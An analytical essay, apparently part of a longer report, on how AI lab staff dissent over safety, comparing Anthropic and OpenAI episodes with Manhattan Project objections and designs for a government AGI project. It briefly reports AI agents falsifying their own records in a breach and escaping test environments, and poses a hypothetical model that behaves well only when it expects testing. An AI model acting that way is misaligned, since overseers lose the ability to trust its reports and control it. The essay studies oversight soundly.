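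He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too, so he was unlikely to be promoting it. Critics pointed out that he had worked on pretraining rather than safety, and that The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive article ready 18 minutes before his first post. People who resign with a message often arrange publicity, which has no bearing on whether the message is true.

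Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

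Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. His admission about the missing plan is more useful because he runs the work that would have to produce one, and it is much harder to dismiss than a recent hire's complaint.

The replies fit the model in sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose that one employee in a company of 100 will criticize it publicly whatever the others do. A second will join if one person has already spoken, a third if two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. But if the second employee quietly resigned last year, the first speaks alone, because everybody else is waiting for at least two people to speak. A quiet resignation can therefore keep many of the remaining employees silent. Coxon spoke as he left, so his colleagues could still count him among those who had spoken.

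A company that lets its alignment lead say such things in public may be unusually open to dissent, or it may listen to dissent and ignore it. Hirschman described the second possibility, drawing on James Thomson's account of officials who doubted the Vietnam War. President Johnson greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubters felt they had done their duty by speaking, and the government felt it had heard both sides, but everyone already knew what the doubters would say and could ignore it. Whether Anthropic's critics have the same role depends on whether the company ever changes its plans because of them.

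### What Anthropic did next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay the day before, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had shared Coxon's worry about AI systems that improve themselves, but wrote that setting a careful pace did not mean halting training. He therefore rejected the ban that Coxon thought might be necessary. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

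That verdict came only five days after the resignation, but little has happened since to overturn it. METR's evaluators, who got unusually close access to the company, had started work there on 12 August, four weeks before Coxon left. The company had also said before he resigned that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. In November it went ahead with its stock market listing, while Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters.

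There is no public evidence that Anthropic delayed a model or tightened a rule because of Coxon. It could have done so privately, or his warning may have made leaders more careful in ways that are hard to trace. Losing one employee meant very little to a company with more than 5,000. His departure had influence through publicity, which puts pressure on legislators as well as on the company. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, though paddo noted that Sanders was already drafting one.

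### A petition that the directors signed

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which began with 1,134 signers and now has 1,171. The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

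The 1,171 signers cannot all be counted as dissenters. They included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement, so staff could sign it without contradicting their bosses. The number shows how many staff want the option of a slowdown, but not how many would risk their jobs for one.

Such a statement can still make later dissent easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Many employees in the study by Milliken and colleagues believed that their coworkers shared a concern but felt unable to raise it. When a thousand people sign their names publicly, employees who were waiting for a few colleagues to go first can see that others are willing to speak.

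### Did staff change OpenAI's politics?

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 2 October that a small group of elite researchers was "wielding extraordinary influence" inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Apart from the petition, her main evidence concerned OpenAI's position on new laws and a political donation by its president, Greg Brockman.

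The case that staff pressure had an effect is strongest for Greg Brockman's political donations. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. The fund expected another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but it never came. Some OpenAI employees saw the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

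Brockman himself gave his employees' reaction as a reason, although the word "distraction" doesn't mean he thought they were right. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) went further and credited the staff with the reversal. But the payment was already late before the Slack message, and Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the fund's spending. Staff probably helped turn the delay into a decision not to pay. The fund kept the first $25 million and also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July a group of employees acted more directly, saying they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival fund.

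The evidence of staff influence is weaker for legislation. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of internal debate, but said the company's positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its technology and how fast it was advancing.

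Both explanations suit the people who gave them. Employees like to think that their arguments worked, and executives would rather follow evidence than give in to their staff. The explanations are also hard to separate, because executives often learn from researchers what the technology can do. If a researcher shows her chief executive an alarming test result and he then supports a bill, both the technology and the researcher contributed to his decision.

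A third explanation is political. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Late support for a bill fits this well, since a company gains little by fighting a law that is going to pass. A fairer test of staff influence would compare these companies with labs whose models improved equally fast but whose employees were less outspoken. If those labs changed position at the same time, staff pressure probably mattered little.

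An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which is some evidence that staff pressure mattered. The investor had less reason than the staff to exaggerate the staff's power. But a lab can back a bill without changing when it trains or releases a model, so influence over its politics is only indirect evidence that staff could stop a dangerous step.

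### Researchers whom nobody elected

Some people in Washington think the researchers already have too much power. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer leading policy. Officials were frustrated by companies that opposed a proposal and later supported it. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to a safety accord it had just signed.

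The underlying complaint is reasonable, because an agreement between a government and a company should not depend on whether a few dozen well-paid, unelected researchers like it. But Altman and Amodei are also unelected, and weakening the researchers would leave more power with the executives. Voters would gain only if a legislature or regulator took over some of the decisions.

A better reason for caution is that staff pressure lacks the features that make a formal veto useful. Staff don't have to meet a rule about evidence, write a decision that others can examine, or allow an appeal. They can also use the pressure for any cause they favor. Fortune (2023) reported that the threat of a mass departure in 2023 restored Altman against the wishes of the board that had dismissed him. The staff with the most influence are those the company would find hardest to replace, and they may not be the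 ones who understand a hazard best.

### Why scarcity gives staff power

Top AI researchers are very scarce, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that refuses their demands may lose them to a competitor. Naval reactor specialists had much less leverage because few other employers could use their skills.

Suppose *n* researchers care about an issue, each has a chance *q* of leaving over it, and each departure costs the company *L*. A director who considers only money will give way when the expected loss, *nqL*, is greater than the cost of giving way. With 50 researchers, a 10% chance that each leaves and a cost of $50 million per departure, the expected loss is $250 million. The director would accept a delay that costs $100 million but refuse a pause that costs $5 billion. Winning the pause would take more than 1,000 researchers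 equally ready to leave.

This may explain why staff seem to have had more success with a donation than with the race itself. Giving up the donation cost OpenAI nothing, and the Brockmans kept $25 million. The calculation also suggests that staff have the most influence over cheap precautions, such as another month of tests, and the least when stopping would be very expensive. The danger may also be greatest then, because a more powerful model is usually worth more to the company.

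Where researchers would go next also limits the force of their threats to leave. If every lab is racing, a researcher who moves to another one hurts her old employer without slowing the field. Coxon left the industry altogether, which few people with such valuable skills would do. Companies can also punish dissenters even when they badly need them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared.

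### When AI agents do the research

Skilled staff may not stay scarce. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded without help 46% of the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

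These agents can't yet replace a good researcher. If a project consists of five such tasks and the agents have an independent 46% chance of completing each one, they complete the whole project only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02). Somebody has to notice and fix the failures. For now, automation may even give the best researchers more leverage, because each can direct many agents and the company loses more output when one leaves.

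But the change could come quickly. If the success rate on each task rose to 90%, agents would complete 59% of the five-task projects, and the cost of losing a researcher might fall from $50 million to $10 million. In the earlier example, the 50 researchers would be just as worried and willing to leave, but their threat would be worth only $50 million, so the director would no longer accept the $100 million delay.

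Automation could also reduce the number of people who see a hazard. A person monitoring training runs might notice a model behaving strangely, and this is the work OpenAI's agents did best. An agent may catch more faults than a tired engineer, but a lab can't assume its agents will always report what they find, because agents involved in the Hugging Face breach falsified some of their own records.

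While they are still hard to replace, staff who want a lasting check have a reason to seek written powers. They could ask for a board committee with a veto over training, or a right of appeal to someone the chief executive did not appoint. Executive Order 12344 similarly gave Rickover's successors legal authority that did not depend on his personal standing. The labs' leaders could still weaken a promise made only in company policy, so staff would do better to get it into law or an agreement that outsiders can enforce.

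### AI workers loyal to one leader

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a leader who hardly needs human staff could seize power illegally. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. If AI systems loyal only to the leader did this work, that check would disappear. The argument also applies to a reckless director with no interest in a coup, who wouldn't have to persuade worried engineers to train the next model if AI agents could do it.

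Employees are a check on a director partly because they differ from one another. If each of 1,000 employees independently had only a 1% chance of reporting a dangerous plan, at least one would almost certainly report it. With ten employees, the chance falls to about 10%. A thousand copies of one AI model may provide even less protection, because they share the same training, and if it makes one copy stay silent about the plan, it may silence them all.

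One response is to train AI systems to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommended rules against helping with coups, even when the request comes from the head of the company. Anthropic adopted a similar idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how its models should behave. The constitution asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Well-trained models could be a stronger check than people, since an AI agent has no salary or career for a director to threaten.

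A director can dismiss an engineer who refuses an order but can't change her conscience. However, the director can have an AI model retrained until it stops refusing. The lab could also keep the refusals in the version it sells and remove them from the version it uses internally. Outside evaluators would have to test the internal version repeatedly to know whether it still refused.

Reporting by AI models is harder to arrange than refusal. The January constitution asked Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for the time being, because Anthropic did not think Claude's judgment was good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. If a lab's agents completed a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, they would send 100 false alarms a day. Models that act against their users' instructions whenever they see fit would also be harder to keep under human control, which is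 one of the hazards that safety staff worry about.

A narrower arrangement would let agents refuse a task and send their reasons to someone outside the director's control, such as an investigator working for a board committee, who would decide what to do. The agents would then need much less judgment, because a mistaken report would waste an investigator's time rather than expose a company secret. But the investigator would need the power to stop the work, because the director could otherwise give the refused task to a second model.

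## Secrecy and state control: the Manhattan Project and plans for a government AI project

AI researchers who lose an argument inside a company can still talk to a reporter or join a rival. They might lose both options in a secret government project, because talking to a reporter might be a crime and there might be no rival. The Manhattan Project shows how objections can fare under such conditions. This history matters again because some people want the US government to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly every mental task) in a single project.

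### Who knows enough to object

Compartmentalization weakens warnings in two ways. Fewer people can recognize a hazard, and those who do may tell fewer people about it.

Recognizing some hazards requires knowing two things, such as how a plant stores a material and how that material behaves. Suppose that a tenth of a plant's 1,000 workers know the first and a tenth know the second. If the two are independent, about ten people know both. If each of them independently has a 20% chance of spotting the hazard, the chance that at least one does is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If secrecy rules keep the two groups separate, so that no one knows both things, no one will spot it.

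In his memoirs, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy created a safety risk at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount dissolved in water start a chain reaction. Most of the workers didn't know they were handling uranium.

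Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, found the problem on a visit about measuring the uranium's purity. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material in the same way. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had a group calculate safe amounts and sent Feynman to explain them. The Army did not want the plant's engineers to know how a chain reaction worked. Feynman answered, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers knew. The Army relented, and the engineers redesigned the storage.

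Feynman liked a good story, so he may have tidied the details. But the warning came from Los Alamos, the part of the project with the fewest internal secrets. Despite Groves's misgivings, Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting there where scientists could discuss one another's work.

Secrecy also limited scrutiny from outside the project. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about the plant under construction at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the inquiry. He got a full explanation only after he became president in April 1945.

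### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. Oppenheimer still took the matter to Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, and the theorists kept checking. A report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the first test, found that the air would always lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, the margin narrowed to a factor of 1.6, and they thought further work was highly desirable.

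This was a good way to handle a technical objection. Teller helped to investigate his own worry, nobody had a reason to hide the answer, and the calculation did not delay the bomb. But everyone who judged the risk belonged to the project, while the risk fell on everyone alive. According to a 1959 article based on an interview with Compton, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe rejected the idea that there was ever such a probability. If there had been, a limit of three in a million would have been less cautious than it sounds, because it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

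### Objections to using the bomb

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, argued against a surprise attack on Japan, warning that it would set off an arms race. The Franck Report instead proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of many countries. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson. In an attached note, Compton wrote that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. Four physicists advising the government, including Compton and Oppenheimer, then concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

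Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, also organized a petition to the president. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, on 24 July. Nichols sent it to Groves on 30 July, and Groves sent it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Truman never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves wanted to use the bomb, and the petition could reach the president only through his office.

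Compton had also ordered a poll of 150 Chicago scientists. Only 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 69 preferred "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Compton took this as support for the government's plans, but some of the 69 may have meant a harmless display. As with the warnings about Challenger, the message became easier for its recipients to accept as it passed up the hierarchy.

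Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. He left after learning late in 1944 that Germany had given up trying. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union and asked him not to tell colleagues why he was going. He told them he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure didn't show other doubters that he agreed with them.

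Some less famous objections help to show why the project heeded some people and not others:

| Objection | Kind | Who raised it | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium storage at Oak Ridge | Technical | Los Alamos physicists | New storage layout | Heeded |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Technical | Teller | Theorists' time | Investigated and dismissed |
| Fallout and weather at the first test | Technical | Project doctors and a forecaster | A delay during talks with Stalin | Partly heeded |
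| Bombing Kyoto | Moral and political | Stimson | Choosing another city | Heeded |
| Bombing without warning | Moral and political | Ralph Bard, a senior Navy official | Loss of surprise | Not heeded |
| Using the bomb on a city | Moral and political | Franck, Szilard and colleagues | Possibly a longer war | Not heeded |

The subject of an objection affects whether it succeeds, but it can't be the whole explanation. Stimson objected to bombing Kyoto because of its cultural importance and because he feared that destroying it would turn the Japanese against the United States. Groves kept asking for Kyoto as a target, but Stimson refused and Truman backed him.

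A dissenter's reputation seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Groves distrusted Szilard so much that he tried to have him interned in 1942. But Franck was widely respected and Bard sat on the committee that advised on the bomb's use, yet neither was more successful. Stimson succeeded because he was Groves's superior and could overrule him.

The best explanation for which warnings succeeded is how much acting on them would have hindered the project. Groves had good reason to fix the storage at Oak Ridge, because an accident there would have delayed the bomb. The doctors who warned about fallout before the July 1945 test in New Mexico had a harder time persuading him. Groves feared that evacuation plans would cause publicity, but let soldiers stand by to move residents. Jack Hubbard, the chief forecaster, had preferred a later date, but Truman wanted a result while he was meeting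 Stalin at Potsdam. Groves and Oppenheimer waited only an hour and a half for a storm to pass. Fallout reached ranches downwind, and nobody evacuated the people there. Afterwards the project's chief doctor, Stafford Warren, advised against another such test within 150 miles of where people lived.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations fully, especially since accepting the objections to using the bomb would also have disrupted the project most. The cases do suggest that a director's good treatment of technical warnings that are easy to act on is weak evidence of how they will treat more disruptive ones.

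### What the US government has in December 2026

Neither of the US government's two best-known AI efforts is a single AGI project. President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but it mainly sets up a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, the order gives general leadership to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and puts Energy Secretary Chris Wright in charge of implementation. Darío Gil, an under secretary at the Department of Energy, directs the mission. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock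 One Year In* (2026).

Gil has far less power than Groves had. The order doesn't let him decide what OpenAI or Anthropic trains. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have offered another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. But both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work. "We are limited by funding", Gil told Wilkinson. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the first year's money went to 297 separate projects.

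Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October 2026 is an AI task force, not a project to build superintelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that Trump had signed an order days earlier replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three others: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and the government's personnel director Scott Kupor. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and the force has no budget or legal authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

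The force has 120 days to recommend policy, so its proposals are due in about February 2027. Its members disagree about how much oversight AI companies need, and Kupor said one outcome might be to divide regulation among several agencies (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). That would be almost the opposite of a single project. The force has told the labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Ferguson's agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Investigating METR could make other outside evaluators more cautious about what they take on, whatever the investigation finds.

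More centralized plans exist. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Two years later the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to seize the AI companies because he thinks their owners are dangerous (Ackerman, 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). People with different politics could therefore support the same government project.

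### One project or several

The best argument for a single project is that it would be freer to stop. In the example of three competing labs, a pause by one lab reduced the chance of disaster only from 9.7% to 7.8%. If the government ran the only project in the West, a pause would halt all frontier training there, though other countries, above all China, could continue.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this argument against several others. Merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing among them, but teams within one project can race too, and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rival companies examine one another's products and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

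The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining everyone's computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would find a pause embarrassing. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to do it, but it would attract more determined thieves.

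Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose misconduct, and fewer people would have access to advanced AI. The project's rules could include checks on its leaders, but the leaders might ignore those checks once they were powerful enough. Competing companies are a more robust check because each has an interest in surviving.

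The loss of competing employers may be the most serious harm to safety dissent. Like naval reactor specialists, top researchers would have few other places to use their skills, and they might be unable to describe their work to a later employer. A director could then refuse their demands more easily. But the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway would be weaker, so an objection would have a better chance of succeeding on its merits.

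### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, thinks secrecy is dangerous whether a company or a government is in charge. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicted that developers would hide the first AGI while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people might check whether those systems were safe, and an equally small group would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He compared this to the Manhattan Project's debate over whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but expected the debate over AI to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

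He also expected the developers to tell the president early. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already supported it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would consult few outside experts because they would be a security risk. An official above the director is therefore not an independent judge if all of the official's information comes from the director.

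Kokotajlo once favored secrecy because he feared that openness would speed up the race. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard anyway and that China would find out. He noted that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposed that developers publish what their strongest systems can do and why they think those systems are safe, and let staff criticize those explanations in public. Developers would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access while keeping the models themselves secure.

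His proposal would help with the problem Segrè discovered by luck, because many more people would know enough to notice a hazard. The claim that rivals would learn little is less convincing, at least for training methods, since knowing that a method works can save them years. Events since 2025 have partly confirmed his prediction. The public learned how strong the labs' internal models were because insiders talked to a reporter, and doing so would be much riskier in a classified project.

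In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) questions the nuclear comparison but argues that it is useful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that. The heads of AI companies likewise make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions. But a launch does its harm within the hour, while a released model does harm later, when many people misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to the public release of a general tool that users can improve. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time to deal with these threats.

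Her distinction also matters for dissent. The scientists at Los Alamos could make the bomb safer to build while leaving the decision to use it to the president. An AI developer can't separate safe development from use so neatly, because a model may cause harm during training or internal use, before any politician has decided what it is for.

### A design for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a government AGI project safer if one happens, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Several of her proposals concern dissent.

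Under her plan, staff and contractors could use a dissent channel that would resolve disputes as well as record them. She takes the idea from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. The objector could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal the result.

Anyone on the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated contact. This would be a rotating senior employee who had no dealings with the model, in case it was persuasive enough to manipulate people. The objector would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and progressively more senior people would have to approve a longer one. The president could also order a halt.

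The time limit is important. Suppose that each of 1,000 staff mistakenly halts training once in ten years, making 100 mistaken halts a year. If each lasts an hour, the project loses about 1% of its training time, but if each lasts a week, it hardly trains at all. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur could misuse the power to halt training, and suggests that staff could instead request a halt and receive a quick decision.

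People who want to take a planned step would have to show that it is safe by presenting a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before giving the model access to more systems. A board of civilian technical experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. The four physicists who advised on the use of the bomb could not make binding decisions.

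Finally, a risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step, but would not manage the project or choose its safety methods. A different team would audit whether people followed the rules. A third would track China's progress and would be separate from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate the threat to justify hurrying. Rotblat's story shows why this would help. He left as soon as he learned that there was no German bomb to race against, but work on the American bomb continued.

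Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and that obeying her rules would probably delay AGI. Her position is consistent, but the rules would come under great pressure. The Shuttle program also had safety requirements it couldn't meet, so it granted thousands of waivers.

### What people may say about classified work

Ordinary whistleblower laws are written for people who can disclose a danger without committing a crime. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, giving defense information to someone not entitled to it can bring up to ten years in prison for each offense. Courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. An employee who told METR or a newspaper about a hazard in a classified model could therefore be imprisoned as well as fired.

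The law does protect some disclosures to officials. Most federal employees can take classified information to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. In some cases they can take it to Congress. Under a separate procedure, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

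An agency head has delayed such a complaint before. In 2019 Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, withheld from Congress a whistleblower complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found urgent and credible. The Justice Department had advised him that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern." Congress received it about three weeks late, after a political fight, and later gave inspectors general the power to decide what counts as urgent.

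Losing a security clearance can end a career in classified work. The law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation, but appeals mostly stay inside the executive branch. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch decides who is trustworthy enough for a clearance. An engineer who lost her clearance would have a much weaker claim to a jury trial than Walter Tamosaitis had at Hanford.

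A separate law covers contractors, with the same "substantial and specific danger" test as the law for federal employees. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this test might exclude many AI risks, because experts disagree about how likely they are. She suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She also suggests that Congress state that the protection covers the dissent channel, because the Office of Special Counsel has called that question untested. The contractor law exempts the intelligence agencies, so a researcher's rights would depend on whether the Department of Energy or an intelligence agency ran the project.

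### Following one objection

Suppose the government has set up a secret AGI project with this design. Ana, a contractor, monitors the training of its largest model and finds signs that the model behaves well only when it predicts that it will be tested. The director thinks she is wrong and wants to finish training before a summit with China in three weeks. Her objection could fail at eight points.

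1. Ana may not realize what she has found. She can read the training records, but another team holds the test results, and she has no clearance to see them. If AI agents prepared the records, they may also have left out what matters.

2. The halt may not happen. The contact is a senior employee who will return to working for the director when the rotation ends, and may ask Ana to wait until the morning.

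3. The halt may end too soon. Ana has an hour to justify it, and her warning goes up to the board only if reviewers find it credible. If "credible" means that she must show the model is dangerous, the burden of proof is back on her. The safer rule would be that training stays stopped until someone else shows that it can resume.

4. The risk estimate may be too uncertain to settle anything. The monitoring team puts the chance of disaster at 2%, and the director's staff put it at 0.1%. No accepted method can show who is right, so the board may choose the number it prefers.

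5. The surrogate may not keep Ana anonymous. If only six people can see those records and four were on leave, the director has two suspects. Compartmentalization makes anonymity weakest for the people with the rarest knowledge. The dissent panel also needs access to the records, and the director may control who gets it.

6. The board may not be independent. With the error rates used for reviewers earlier, a board of five that needs four votes would approve only 0.7% of unsafe steps. If three members always vote with the director, it approves 36%, because only one of the other two has to make a mistake (1 − 0.8²). Congress could require experts from different backgrounds, but it would also have to stop the president from removing them at will. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies on which Hastings-Woodhouse models the board.

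7. The director may avoid the vote or ignore it. The rest of the training could go ahead as a "diagnostic run" that doesn't count as one of the steps needing approval. If the board does vote no, the director could ask the president to order the contact to restart training. That would break the law, but in a secret project very few people would know.

8. Outside help may come too late. Ana can go to an inspector general, but 14 days for a decision and seven for the agency's head to act add up to the three weeks before the summit. By the time the committees read her complaint, the model has finished training. If she goes to a reporter instead, she risks prison.

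Ana could be wrong, and the director could be right that she has mistaken a harmless quirk for deception. The procedure should make it easy to find out. Oppenheimer did this when he sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the calculations and permission to explain them. The equivalent here would be to let Ana and one expert from outside the director's control see the test results on the first day.

Congress could remove much of the delay by requiring the project to report every halt to the intelligence committees the same day, along with the objector's reasons and any decision to resume. Ana could then reach the committees without becoming a whistleblower. The committees would need cleared technical staff who could understand the reports, and each extra reader would make a leak somewhat more likely. They would also need a quick way to keep training stopped, because a report alone would not prevent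 the director from resuming it.
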